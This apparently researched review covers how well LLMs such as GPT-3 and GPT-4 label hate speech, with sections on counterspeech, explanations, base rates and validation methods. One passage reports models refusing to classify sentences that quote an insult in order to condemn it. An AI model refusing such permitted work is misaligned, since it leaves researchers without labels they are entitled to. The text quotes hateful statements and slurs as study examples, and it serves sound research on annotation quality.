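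Counterspeech depends on this distinction because it can repeat a hateful claim in order to reject it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) includes a reply that begins "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes", which repeats the whole hateful claim word for word. Across the paper's larger set of replies, which also covered misinformation, replies shared an average of 3.4 consecutive words with the statements they answered.

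The speaker's identity matters less for quoted slurs than for reclaimed ones. Dorn and colleagues' annotators were less likely to find a post by someone outside the targeted group harmful if it quoted a slur, discussed the word or answered an insult, though they also marked more of these posts as uncertain.

Gligorić and colleagues had three OpenAI models classify texts in two separate tasks, one on whether a text used hateful language or mentioned it, and the other on whether it was hate speech. The hateful statements came paired with replies written by human experts, and every reply counted as harmless.

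| System | Mention mistaken for use | Counterspeech flagged as hate | Hate speech missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 18.0% | 25.6% | 13.3% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 6.8% | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 8.9% | 20.0% |
| Perspective API (identity attack) | not tested | 21.1% | 33.3% |

The top row is the most relevant to text-davinci-003 because it covers gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI named as its official replacement. That model flagged about a quarter of the counterspeech. However, the two models are not a perfect match, since Gligorić and colleagues describe the newer one as lacking RLHF, which text-davinci-003 had. If text-davinci-003 behaved similarly, a count of hateful posts based on its labels would have included many by people arguing against hate.

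The percentages for flagged counterspeech appear to come from only 90 replies, so they are rough. The difference between GPT-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is too large to be explained by the small sample, but the difference between GPT-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo could be due to chance. The researchers also left the temperature at 1, which adds some randomness to each label.

Gligorić and colleagues argue that confusing mention with use causes the false alarms. In their combined results for hate speech and a similar test on misinformation, GPT-4 flagged 15.8% of the replies whose mention it had mistaken for use, compared with 4.5% of those it had classified correctly. This fits their explanation, but some replies may be harder to judge and cause both kinds of error. GPT-4 also mistook a fifth of the mentions for uses but flagged less than half that share as hate, so a model can recognise a reply as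 harmless without getting the distinction right.

GPT-4 flagged two of the seven replies that contained quotation marks (28.6%) and six of the 83 that did not (7.2%). This sample is far too small to establish whether quotation marks make a flag more likely. The same pattern appeared in the misinformation test, where it was statistically significant for GPT-4 (25.0% against 9.8%). One explanation is that exact quotations tend to contain harsher language than paraphrases do.

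The error rate also depended on which group the original hate had attacked. GPT-4 flagged 12.2% of replies defending Jewish people and 9.1% of those defending people of colour, but only 1.2% of those defending women and 0.8% of those defending migrants. A researcher who used these labels would therefore overestimate hostility toward Jewish people and people of colour more than hostility toward women and migrants.

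Other models showed the same weakness. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Combat Online Hate* reports a zero-shot test of GPT-3.5 and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on HateCheck's test sentences, with a prompt that asked only for a yes or no. GPT-3.5 correctly labeled 73% of the harmless sentences as not hateful and Llama 2 only 46%, although they caught 98% and 100% of the hateful ones. Both models had higher error rates on counterspeech that quoted or referred to hate.

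Part of that result may come from the scoring. When a model refused to process a sentence because it contained offensive language, the researchers recorded the answer as "hateful". A sentence that quotes an insult to condemn it could easily trigger such a refusal. The refusal is still a problem for anyone who needs a label, but it does not show that the model classified the sentence as an attack.

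With a longer prompt that added context, GPT-3.5 correctly labeled more of the harmless sentences (82%) but caught fewer of the hateful ones (85%). HateCheck has more hateful sentences than harmless ones, so overall accuracy fell from 89% to 84%.

The current models that Wang and Song tested score high on HateCheck, which suggests that the problem has shrunk for short, familiar sentences. However, a model could still do poorly on counterspeech despite a high overall score.

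### Teaching the distinction in the prompt

A prompt can include an explanation of the difference between use and mention. Gligorić and colleagues told GPT-4 that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful. They also tried giving examples of each, and combining the instruction and examples with a request to reason step by step about whether the text used or mentioned the problematic language before choosing a label.

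| Added to GPT-4's prompt | Counterspeech flagged as hate | Hate speech detected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.9% | 80.0% |
| Instruction | 5.4% | 79.8% |
| Examples | 5.0% | 79.8% |
| Instruction, examples and step-by-step reasoning | 1.6% | 77.6% |

The full version removed more than four fifths of the false alarms while missing slightly more hate. The reported relative changes are consistent with false alarms falling from 23 to 4 and the model losing 2 of 67 correct detections. With counts this small, another sample could give a noticeably different result. The pattern is still more encouraging than if the model had simply applied a higher threshold for hate, which would have lost many more correct detections.

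The instruction alone keeps the prompt zero-shot and achieved nearly half of the improvement. A researcher labelling posts about racism or antisemitism, where quotations are common, could easily add a sentence or two on this point. They would need to check the effect on their own data, since Gligorić and colleagues tested carefully written replies and online arguments are messier.

A rule that exempts mentions also lets through someone who writes "I'm only repeating what everyone says about them" and then adds the insult. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that people can hide their intentions behind mentioned language and that hateful material might spread as counterspeech. Their test does not measure this risk, because every mention in it came from a sincere reply.

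The remedy also helps less with reclaimed slurs. It depends on whether the writer is repeating someone else's words, but a person who proudly calls herself a dyke is using the word herself. Her post needs a different rule, and applying that rule requires knowing or guessing who she is.

### What the previous comment adds

People often omit quotation marks online, and a reply may refer to hate without repeating it in full. In one comment that GPT-3.5 flagged on r/worldnews, a user asked whether someone knew of "other businessmen in the world besides your Jew Boogeyman". By writing "your", the user attributes the prejudice to the other person, and Kumar and colleagues read the comment as a defence of Jewish people. Anyone who saw the comment being answered would recognise this defence much more easily.

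To test how much this kind of context helps, the researchers collected 8,859 comments on which GPT-3.5 had disagreed with Reddit's moderators. For the 4,131 that replied to another comment, they ran the model again with both comments in the prompt and asked whether it would remove the reply. This corrected 40% of the false positives but only 6% of the false negatives, or 35% of the errors overall.

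Those three percentages imply that about 85% of the errors were false positives, so adding the extra comment corrected roughly 1,400 false positives and fewer than 40 misses. This imbalance makes sense for counterspeech, because a harsh sentence can become harmless once the reader sees what provoked it, but context usually doesn't make an overlooked insult easier to detect.

The test covered every kind of rule violation on dozens of forums, and Kumar and colleagues do not report how many of the corrected comments contained slurs or replied to hateful comments. The rerun also left out comments the model had already judged correctly, so it could not show whether seeing the parent comment sometimes leads the model to mistake a real attack for a justified reply.

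Moderators also leave up some comments that break the rules, as the r/worldnews review showed. When GPT-3.5 had correctly flagged one of these comments, the apparent correction made the label worse.

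## Do its explanations help people catch its mistakes?

GPT-3's explanations do not reliably help people catch its mistakes. The model could write a convincing explanation for a wrong label, and these explanations sometimes swayed crowd workers towards its answer. Newer studies have found ways to make explanations more useful, mainly by including evidence that the reviewer has missed or giving reasons for more than one label.

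According to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), the main purpose of explanations in abuse detection is to help human moderators judge faster, more accurately and more consistently. Explanations matter most when the label is wrong, because a reviewer who accepts a correct label without reading the explanation does just as well.

### Arguing for either label

*Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (2023) tested how GPT-3's explanations affect readers. The paper calls the model only "GPT-3", so it may not have been text-davinci-003. The researchers prompted the model to explain either why a post was hateful or why it was not, so the model only had to argue for a conclusion it was given.

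The 2,400 evaluators rated the explanations highly for fluency, informativeness, persuasiveness and logical soundness. But the study found that persuasive explanations could lead people to the wrong judgement, and that an explanation's persuasiveness depended on the prompt.

High ratings for soundness offer little protection against mistakes. Suppose someone writes, "My neighbour says immigrants are disgusting and I'm sick of hearing it." An explanation might read, "The post describes immigrants as disgusting, which demeans people for their origin." This is fluent, quotes the post and reaches a logical conclusion, but it leaves out that the writer is objecting to the insult.

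Huang and colleagues found a similar risk with ChatGPT. MTurk workers rated its explanations of 100 implicitly hateful tweets clearer than human ones (5.39 against 4.68 on a seven-point scale) and about equally informative. The human explanations were easy to improve on in clarity because they were short notes from the Latent Hatred dataset, such as "non-white people are enemies".

The researchers also showed workers explanations when they tested the 159 tweets that ChatGPT had not labelled hateful. Scores run from −1 (all "not hateful") to +1 (all "hateful").

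| Workers saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| Tweet only | −0.41 |
| Tweet and ChatGPT's explanation | −0.52 |
| Tweet and human explanation | +0.29 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's explanations reinforced what readers already thought, which could mislead them when its label is wrong. They consider the human explanations less convincing because the average with them was 0.29, which is closer to zero than the −0.52 with ChatGPT's. But the human explanations moved the average by 0.70, and ChatGPT's moved it by only 0.11. Workers already leaned towards ChatGPT's answer, which left less room for change, but its explanations still covered only about a fifth of the remaining distance to −1, while the human ones covered half the distance to +1.

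The evidence for reinforcement is also weaker than it looks. The paper reports a t-statistic of −13.75 for the change from −0.41 to −0.52, which would be extremely unlikely to arise by chance. But each tweet's score is an average of three answers worth −1, 0 or +1, so it must be a multiple of one third. Even with the smallest spread this allows, the t-statistic could not exceed about 7 in magnitude. The published figure would fit a comparison with the human explanations much better. With a more realistic spread of about 0.5, the effect of ChatGPT's explanations would be borderline statistically significant.

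Notes that stated the hidden insult as a fact had the larger effect. A reader who sees "non-white people are enemies" beside an ambiguous tweet knows what to look for, no matter who wrote the note.

### A reason is not a record of the decision

An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what produced the label, and it can be persuasive without being faithful. Huang and colleagues' prompt asked for a yes or no and then a one-sentence explanation, so the explanation could not have influenced the answer. The model generated the explanation as a plausible continuation of the answer it had already written.

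One of their examples shows the consequence. A tweet asked whether identitarianism, a white nationalist ideology, was a more viable option than the "alt right" label. ChatGPT answered three times:

- It was unclear, because the tweet named a group known for racist views but contained no hateful content itself.
- Yes, because the tweet promoted a white-centred future.
- No, because the tweet only compared two ideologies and asked for an opinion.

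Each reason sounds sensible by itself, so a reviewer who saw only one wouldn't know that the model had also generated a reason for the opposite answer. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and samples its answers at temperature 1, about four in ten of its explanations will support "no", and their wording may not show how close the two probabilities were.

When a model gives its reason before the label, the reason can affect the decision but may still leave out other factors that did. For example, a model could cite a post's tone when the name of a group was the deciding factor. A researcher can check by editing the post. If the model gives the word "disgusting" as its reason for flagging a post and still flags it after that word is replaced, the stated reason was at best incomplete. The wording of reasons can also come from the prompt. In Chance and Chang's test of reclaimed slurs,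 models repeated the definitions they had just received.

### Overlap with the words people marked

Roy and colleagues measured whether text-davinci-003 gave the same reasons as human annotators, which is different from measuring faithfulness. On HateXplain and ToxicSpans, they asked the model to extract the words it had found hateful, offensive or toxic. They compared these with the words annotators had marked, using sentence-BLEU, a score that runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical).

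| Model | HateXplain | HateXplain, with definitions | ToxicSpans | ToxicSpans, with definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 0.05 | 0.0007 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Flan-T5-large | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.43 |

Text-davinci-003 had the lowest score of the three on HateXplain and, without definitions, the highest on ToxicSpans. BLEU was designed for machine translation, where word order matters, so it counts sequences of words as well as single words. It calculates what share of the model's single words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, also appear in the human version. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the model's version is too short. The model's score of 0.05 therefore does not mean that it found only 5% of the right words.

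This works badly for lists of words. If an annotator marks "immigrants are disgusting" and the model returns "immigrants, disgusting", both of the model's words are right, but the sequence "immigrants disgusting" does not occur in the human version. The share for two-word sequences is therefore zero, and so is the geometric mean, unless the program applies a correction called smoothing. A one-word list has no sequences of two or more words, so its score depends entirely on how the program handles that case. Some of the gap between 0.05 and 0.45 may therefore come from the length and format of the marked passages.

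For the implicit hate dataset, the researchers asked each model for a 15-word explanation and compared it with the human note using BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning. Text-davinci-003 scored 0.79 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 scored 0.85. Unadjusted BERTScores tend to be high even for unrelated sentences, so 0.79 is hard to interpret.

The low HateXplain score suggests that a reviewer who relied on text-davinci-003's list of words would often look at different words from those that annotators considered important. Even a perfect overlap score would not show that an explanation was faithful, because a model could list every slur in a post and still have based its label on something else.

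### Crowd workers and professional moderators

A model's label can influence people even without a persuasive explanation. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowd workers labelled texts for subjective tasks, some of them with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions made workers more confident and moved their labels towards the model's, but did not make them faster.

This can make a model look much better than it is. For some labels, F1 was as much as 0.56 higher when the researchers scored the models against labels from people who had seen the suggestions than against labels from people who had not. If a team has reviewers approve a model's labels and counts the approvals as evidence of accuracy, it is partly measuring the model's influence on the reviewers.

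Professional moderators may be harder to sway. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) had 25 experienced Snapchat moderators judge 2,400 posts each. A third of the posts came with no explanation, and a third came with the general policy rule the post supposedly broke. The rest came with structured explanations, which highlighted parts of the post and described what was wrong with them. For example, in "immigrants are parasites", the explanation would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

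Structured explanations saved moderators 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average time. The general rules had no measurable effect on speed, and most moderators said they looked at them only when in doubt. Neither significantly changed accuracy.

The researchers planted errors to see whether the moderators would follow them. In each setting, 10% of the posts broke no rule, and another 10% broke one but came with a wrong explanation in the two settings with explanations. Accuracy did not change significantly on these posts either. With 25 moderators and 80 posts of each kind per setting, each comparison used about 2,000 judgements per setting, so a large effect would probably have shown up.

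This is encouraging, but it is not a test of GPT-3. The explanations came from a human-annotated dataset because the best model for producing them had an F1 of only about 53%, and the researchers worried that poor explanations would hide any benefit from good ones. Only a small minority of the explanations were wrong. If a model often made mistakes, moderators might ignore its explanations altogether, which would remove both the time savings and the risk.

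### Explanations that improved accuracy

An explanation can only improve a reviewer's decision if it contains something the reviewer would not otherwise use. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, turn this into a measure:

value of an explanation = best accuracy possible with the recommendation and the explanation − best accuracy possible with the recommendation alone

By this measure, the explanation "this post is hateful because it attacks a group" adds no value for someone who has already seen the label "hateful". Guo and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to pick out textual cues that an earlier recommendation had missed, and rewarded it based on how much those cues improved the best possible decision.

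In one test, 232 people judged whether conversations between people and chatbots were toxic. Everyone saw a recommendation from one demographic group of annotators. A judgement counted as correct if it matched the majority view of all annotators.

| Help in addition to the recommendation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.8% |
| Cues that the recommendation had missed | 60.9% |
| Cues chosen without regard to the recommendation | 48.0% |
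| Another model's prediction, with no reasons | 48.2% |

Showing people the missed cues raised their accuracy by 11 percentage points. Showing them only the prediction did not help, although in principle it carried the most useful information. Even with the best help, people got about four in ten conversations wrong, so the method improves performance on a hard task but is not a dependable safeguard. The method also required training on labelled conversations, which a zero-shot annotator does not have.

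Reviewers could instead see the arguments on both sides. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*. They asked 450 people to report illegal posts under the right provision of German criminal law, for offences that included hate speech, incitement, banned symbols and drug sales. One group saw a single suggested provision with a reason, another saw arguments for and against several provisions, and a third had no AI help. The researchers made the AI wrong on one of two illegal posts for each person who had its help.

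| | One suggestion with a reason | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct choices when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The arguments helped most when the AI's mistake was plausible, such as suggesting the incitement provision for a case of hate speech, even though the AI still gave stronger arguments for the wrong provision.

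The better format depends on how often the AI is right. If that share is *p*, the expected accuracy is:

one suggestion: 0.867*p* + 0.46(1 − *p*)

both sides: 0.82*p* + 0.74(1 − *p*)

The two are equal when the model's accuracy, *p*, is about 0.86. Below that, arguments on both sides give better results. Text-davinci-003's accuracy of 0.71 on ToxicSpans would be well below this threshold, and GPT-5-mini's 0.87 on HateBench would be almost exactly at it. Those were different tasks, so this is only a rough guide. But platforms tend to send reviewers the difficult cases, on which any model is likely to be less accurate than it is on average.

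The experiment did not test whether explanations help people catch text-davinci-003's most common error, flagging harmless posts, because all the posts with AI help were illegal and people only had to choose the right provision. Seeing arguments on both sides did not make people more restrained. When the AI suggested an overly broad provision, 91.7% of those who saw both sides chose a severe measure such as removal, compared with 81.5% of those who saw one suggestion, although this difference could be due to chance.

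### Labelling before seeing the model's answer

Another way to limit the model's influence is to have a person label the post first. Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin (2026) did this in *When Hate Meets Facts* for 1,615 claims from a white supremacist forum. The task was to decide whether a claim needed fact-checking, not whether it was hateful. A human expert and an open model, OLMo2-32B, labelled every claim separately. A second expert made the final decision when they disagreed or when the model gave three different answers in three runs. This expert saw both labels in random order, without knowing which was the model's.

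The second expert had to judge 754 claims, and sided with the human on 78% of them and with the model on 18%. The final labels had a kappa of 0.80 with labels produced entirely by people, which somewhat overstates the agreement because the first expert's labels went into both sets. The two experts made about 2,400 judgements in all, compared with about 4,900 for the fully human version.

If the first expert and the model make the same mistake on a claim, the second expert never sees it. With hate speech, this could easily happen when neither recognises a coded term, or when both take a reclaimed slur for an insult.

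## Can research or moderation rely on its labels?

Research and moderation cannot rely on GPT-3's labels without a human-labelled sample from the same source. Most posts on an ordinary platform are harmless, so even a modest false positive rate produces far more false alarms than correct flags. If that rate differs between groups, the labels can also show differences in hostility that don't exist. Statistical methods can correct for this, but when hate is rare, labels as noisy as GPT-3's save little human work.

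### When toxic posts are rare

In the balanced test by Kumar and colleagues, GPT-3 (possibly text-davinci-003) had a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.73, so it flagged 3,650 of the 5,000 toxic comments. These made up 71% of its flags, so it flagged 3,650 / 0.71 = 5,141 comments in all. The other 1,491 were non-toxic, which gives a false positive rate of 1,491 / 5,000 = 0.298.

Suppose the same model labels 10,000 posts of which 2% are toxic:

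| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Toxic** | 146 | 54 | 200 |
| **Not toxic** | 2,920 | 6,880 | 9,800 |
| **Total** | 3,066 | 6,934 | 10,000 |

The model flags 31% of the posts, and only 4.8% of those (146 of 3,066) are toxic. A researcher who used the share of flagged posts as the toxicity rate would overstate it fifteenfold.

If the error rates are known, the true share can be worked out from the flagged share:

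flagged share = recall × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Here that gives (0.3066 − 0.298) / (0.73 − 0.298) = 0.02, which is correct. But the top of the fraction is a small difference between two large numbers, so a slightly wrong false positive rate ruins the estimate:

| Assumed false positive rate | Estimated share of toxic posts |
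|---|---|
| 0.278 | 6.3% |
| 0.288 | 4.2% |
| 0.298 (correct) | 2.0% |
| 0.308 | −0.3% |

Even a sample of 5,000 non-toxic comments gives the false positive rate only to within about 1.3 percentage points, which makes the estimated share uncertain by almost 3 points. Estimating the share to within half a point would take about 165,000 labelled non-toxic comments. Labelling 3,000 random posts by hand would give the same precision without any model. The false positive rate may also differ on another platform.

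A stricter cutoff helps, but not enough for automatic removal. When GPT-4 flagged only the comments it rated 10 out of 10, its precision on the balanced set was 94% and its recall was 25%. If only 2% of posts were toxic, its precision would fall to about 24%. The problem persists in current models. GPT-5.1 had very low precision on a full day of tweets.

### A live test on Reddit

Kumar and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 on Reddit comments in late 2023. They collected new comments, checked 24 hours later which ones moderators had removed, and analysed the 62 forums with enough data. Moderators removed about 2% of comments on average, with rates from 0.2% on a college football forum to 15.7% on r/legaladvice.

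| | Balanced test | Live test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 90% |
| Precision | 83% | 6.2% |
| Recall | 43% | 29% |

The higher accuracy is misleading, because leaving up every comment would have scored about 98%. The fall in precision comes mostly from the rarity of removed comments. Both columns imply a false positive rate of about 9%, and with recall unchanged at 43%, a removal rate of 2% would by itself reduce precision to about 9%. (These are rough figures because the published results summarise many forums.)

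Some of these false alarms were probably violations that the moderators had missed. If 48% were, as in the r/worldnews review, GPT-3.5's precision would be about 51%. If 95% were, the share of Crossmod's flags that moderators judged correct, its precision would be about 95%. But then about 8% of all comments would have broken a rule unnoticed, four times as many as the moderators removed, which seems high. Kumar and colleagues conclude that precision against past decisions is a poor measure of a live moderation tool, and that researchers should evaluate such tools together with moderators.

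Only 6.2% of the comments GPT-3.5 flagged were removable, but that is three times the average rate, so the flags could help moderators decide what to read first. They couldn't replace other ways of finding removable comments, because GPT-3.5 missed 71% of the comments that moderators removed.

### Would the same post get the same label again?

With an identical prompt, usually yes. Morbidoni and Sarra ran four prompts about misogyny five times each on gpt-3.5-turbo, at temperature 1.

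| Prompt | Kappa between runs | No clear yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Question ending "(yes/no)" | 0.96 | 17% |
| Question allowing only "Yes" or "No" | 0.98 | 4% |
| Description of categories, then "(yes/no)" | 0.87 | 7% |
| Description of categories, then only "Yes" or "No" | 0.91 | 2% |

A stricter instruction removed most of the unusable replies. The researchers counted any reply that didn't begin with "Yes" as "not misogynistic". This rule matched the annotators' judgments for the 1.5% of posts where the reply cited a lack of context, since they had judged all of those posts harmless. But it could hide missed misogyny in other posts, because some posts that stereotyped women also got hedged replies.

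Rewording the question changed the labels more than repeating it did. Across seven wordings, kappa between pairs ranged from 0.74 to 0.94. The published scores imply that the model flagged about 15% of posts when asked about "contempt or prejudice towards women" and about 24% when asked about "any discriminatory attitudes towards women". Experts had labelled 10% misogynistic. The two wordings had similar F1 scores (0.52 and 0.48), so a researcher who checked only F1 would not have seen that the second wording raised the apparent amount of misogyny by more than half.

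Some newer models are also sensitive to question order. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed their ten questions about each comment, four of the nine models became significantly less likely to choose the more hateful answers. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of moving up one step to a more hateful answer fell by almost half. These four models were the least capable of the nine, and the stronger ones changed little.

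Model updates can have larger effects. The drop in GPT-3.5's recall between March and June 2023 reduced its median F1 on the Reddit moderation task from 0.68 to 0.53. If 2% of comments broke the rules, the underlying precision and recall imply that the older version would flag about 22% of comments and the newer one about 9%. Researchers who changed versions halfway through a study could easily mistake the fall in flagged comments for an improvement in users' behaviour.

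Some updates have little effect. Pangakis and Wolken ran 14 annotation tasks with GPT-4 in April 2023 and again in November, and F1 rose by only 0.022. But a researcher can't tell how much an update has changed the results without testing the new version on posts that people have labelled.

### Replication after the withdrawal

Since OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003 in January 2024, nobody outside the company has been able to repeat a measurement made with it. If researchers published the model's individual labels, others can still recalculate the scores, compare the labels with better gold labels or look for mistakes in the analysis. They cannot try another prompt, label new posts with the same model or measure its confidence in a label.

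Roy and colleagues' scores for implicit hate are compatible with several patterns of error. While text-davinci-003 was still available, rerunning it on their 2,147 posts would have cost a few dollars and shown which pattern occurred. Running it on the comments that Kumar and colleagues used might also have shown whether it was their "GPT-3".

Rerunning the study on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the official replacement, tests whether the finding holds for a different model. If the results differ, the original may have been wrong, or the two models may label posts differently. Long-term studies have a similar problem, since changing models creates a break in the data.

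Pangakis and Wolken suggest open models as a remedy. A researcher can store the exact weights and run them years later. Some developers also disclose more about the training data, which makes it easier to check whether it included the test posts. An open model may be less accurate, but researchers can keep studying its errors.

### How often do model labels lead to wrong conclusions?

False alarms, like missed attacks, can distort comparisons between groups. Suppose 2% of posts about each of two groups are hateful, and a model finds 73% of them. If it wrongly flags 10% of the harmless posts about one group and 13% of those about the other, it will flag 11.3% and 14.2% of all posts about them, respectively. With 5,000 posts per group, that difference is highly statistically significant, even though both groups receive the same amount of hate.

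Baumann and colleagues found wrong conclusions 31% of the time even with the best models' labels, across 2,361 hypotheses of the kind "posts containing this word are more often hateful than other posts". For each one, they ran a regression with human labels and another with a model's labels, and compared the results at the 5% significance level. GPT-4o's labels produced three kinds of error:

- a significant difference in 26.3% of cases where the human labels showed none
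- no significant difference in 31.7% of cases where the human labels showed one
- a significant difference in the opposite direction in 4.3% of cases where the human labels showed one

The 31% figure gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference: (26.3% + 31.7% + 4.3%) / 2. Three of the tasks used the extremist tweets from Latent Hatred:

| Task | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B | Gemma-3-1B |
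|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, implicit or no hate | 26% | 33% | 56% |
| Six kinds of implicit hate | 34% | 36% | 57% |
| Target of the tweet | 39% | 38% | 55% |

Random labels had an error rate of about 53% across all the tasks, so the smallest model was no better than chance here.

These rates probably overstate the danger somewhat. A p-value of 0.04 with human labels and 0.06 with model labels counts as a wrong conclusion, even if the two estimates are almost identical. GPT-4o's estimate differed significantly from the human one in only 61% of the cases where its labels led to a wrong conclusion. Most of the hypotheses about hate speech also came from splitting tweets by keyword rather than from questions researchers had asked, and the human labels contain errors too. The 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

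Still, the labels' accuracy was a poor guide to whether conclusions drawn from them were reliable. On one task, some labels with an F1 of 0.93 led to wrong conclusions half the time. Results close to the significance threshold were the least reliable.

A researcher could also pick a model and prompt to get a desired result. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one of the combinations tested produced a false positive. Restricting the choice to the seven best models reduced this only to 70%. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend registering the model and prompt before the analysis and reporting every combination tried.

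### Correcting the labels with a random sample

A small set of expert labels can remove the bias from a large set of model labels. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, call their method design-based supervised learning. They were responding to simulations like one in which the labels were 90% accurate, yet the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. The method works as follows:

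1. The language model labels every post.
2. The researcher randomly selects some posts for experts to label. Every post must have a known chance of selection, π, greater than zero.
3. A small statistical model learns to predict the expert label from the language model's label and other information about the post. The researcher splits the posts into groups so that the prediction for each post, *g*, comes from a model trained on the other groups.
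4. The researcher calculates a corrected value for every post.
5. The corrected values replace the labels in the analysis.

The formula for step 4 is:

corrected value = *g* + (*R* / π) × (*Y* − *g*)

*Y* is the expert label (1 for hateful, 0 for not hateful), and *R* is 1 if an expert labelled the post and 0 otherwise. When *R* is 0, the corrected value is the prediction.

Suppose the prediction is 1 for ten harmless posts and experts label one post in ten, so π = 0.1. On average, they label one of these ten posts, and they give it a 0. Its corrected value is 1 + 10 × (0 − 1) = −9. The other nine keep the value 1, so the total is 0, the true number of hateful posts. The −9 offsets the errors in the nine posts that experts didn't check, though it makes no sense as a label for a single post.

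The corrected estimate is right on average even when the model's labels are bad, but bad labels save little expert work. The table shows approximately how many expert labels a study would save when estimating the share of toxic posts, compared with reaching the same precision by labelling a simple random sample without a model. It assumes that 2% of posts are toxic and that experts label one post in ten.

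| Model labels | Expert labels saved |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, posts selected at random | less than 2% |
| GPT-3, flagged posts selected 2.4 times as often | 19% |
| A model with recall 0.90 and false positive rate 0.01 | about 50% |

The middle row shows the benefit of choosing carefully which posts experts label. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) develops this idea into confidence-driven inference, a method that uses the model's stated confidence to choose which posts people label. It reduced the human labels needed by more than 25% in studies of politeness, stance and bias. In theory, its estimates are never less accurate than those from human labels alone.

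The strongest reason for optimism about model labels is that they can make a sample of human labels more useful even if they aren't good enough to replace human labels. They are also cheap. Pangakis and Wolken labelled about 75,000 texts with GPT-4 for less than $500.

The corrections did less well in tests by Baumann and colleagues. Combining human and model labels without a correction produced false positives 30% to 38% of the time, compared with about 10% for 100 human labels alone. Confidence-driven inference reduced false positives to the intended 5%, but corrected analyses missed real differences far more often than uncorrected ones, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using only those labels gave the lowest overall error rate, about 20%.

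The two sets of results may be compatible. The guarantee of never doing worse applies to large samples. Many of the tasks that Baumann and colleagues tested included rare categories, for which 100 human labels contain few positive cases. A researcher studying a rare kind of hate on a small budget may therefore be better off analysing the human labels alone.

### Can a model take an annotator's place?

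In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025), the model competes with each human annotator in turn. The test sets one person's labels aside and checks, post by post, whether that person or the model agrees better with the remaining annotators. It then compares how often each does at least as well as the other:

difference = share of posts where the person does at least as well − share where the model does

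The model wins against that person if the difference is significantly smaller than a chosen allowance, ε, which reflects the lower cost of machine labels. It passes the test if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Suppose the person does at least as well on 85% of posts and the model on 80%, with an allowance of 0.1. The difference of 0.05 is within the allowance, but with 100 posts its standard error is about 0.06, which is too large for the model to win. With 500 posts, the standard error falls to about 0.026 and the model wins, even though it is slightly worse than the person.

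This test requires the same annotators to label every post, which crowd workers rarely do. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each post, replaces one with the model's label and checks whether the labels then agree less. The test often needed only about 100 items. The 18 models tested passed in about half of the setups, and the result depended mainly on the task.

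Passing the test shows that a model agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. That is a low standard when the annotators barely agree, as with reclaimed slurs. Baumann and colleagues also found that models could pass the original test and still lead to wrong statistical conclusions, because replacing one annotator on a panel is less risky than replacing them all.

### A validation procedure

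Pangakis and Wolken recommend writing a codebook, testing the prompt on 250 human-labelled texts, revising it after seeing the errors, and measuring final performance on 1,000 other texts. The version below adds steps for problems specific to hate speech.

1. **Fix the question.** Write guidelines that cover quotation, reclaimed slurs and attacks on individuals. Decide before testing which error rates would be acceptable, since a queue for human review can tolerate more false alarms than automatic removal.
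2. **Sample the real feed.** Select posts at random, with extra flagged posts, and record each post's chance of selection. A purely random sample of 1,000 posts with 2% hate contains only about 20 hateful ones, which leaves a recall of 0.73 uncertain by almost 20 percentage points either way.
3. **Label without the model.** Have at least two trained people label each post before they see the model's answer, and record where they disagree.
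4. **Revise, then freeze.** Improve the prompt on one part of the sample. Then save the exact prompt, model version, settings and rule for unusable replies, and measure precision and recall on the rest, weighting the posts to match the real feed.
5. **Test the difficult posts separately.** If counterspeech makes up 1% of the feed, a model that flags all of it loses only one point of accuracy. About 100 posts of each kind will reveal large problems:
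   - **Implicit attacks:** mix them with harmless posts about the same groups and subjects. Check whether the model finds the attack and names the right target.
   - **Reclaimed slurs:** have members of the relevant community label them. Run the model with and without information about the author.
   - **Quoted hate:** pair hateful posts with replies that repeat and reject them. Include the comment being answered if the model will see it in real use.
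6. **Vary what should not matter.** Repeat the labelling with a reworded question, a different order of questions or labels, and a second model. If the main finding changes, report that.
7. **Consider a trained classifier.** With 250 human-labelled examples, GPT-4 beat BERT on 18 of the 27 tasks that Pangakis and Wolken tested. With 1,000 examples, BERT won on 10 of the 14 tasks with enough data.
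8. **Correct the estimate.** Use the random sample to correct any reported share or comparison, and show the result from the human labels alone beside it.

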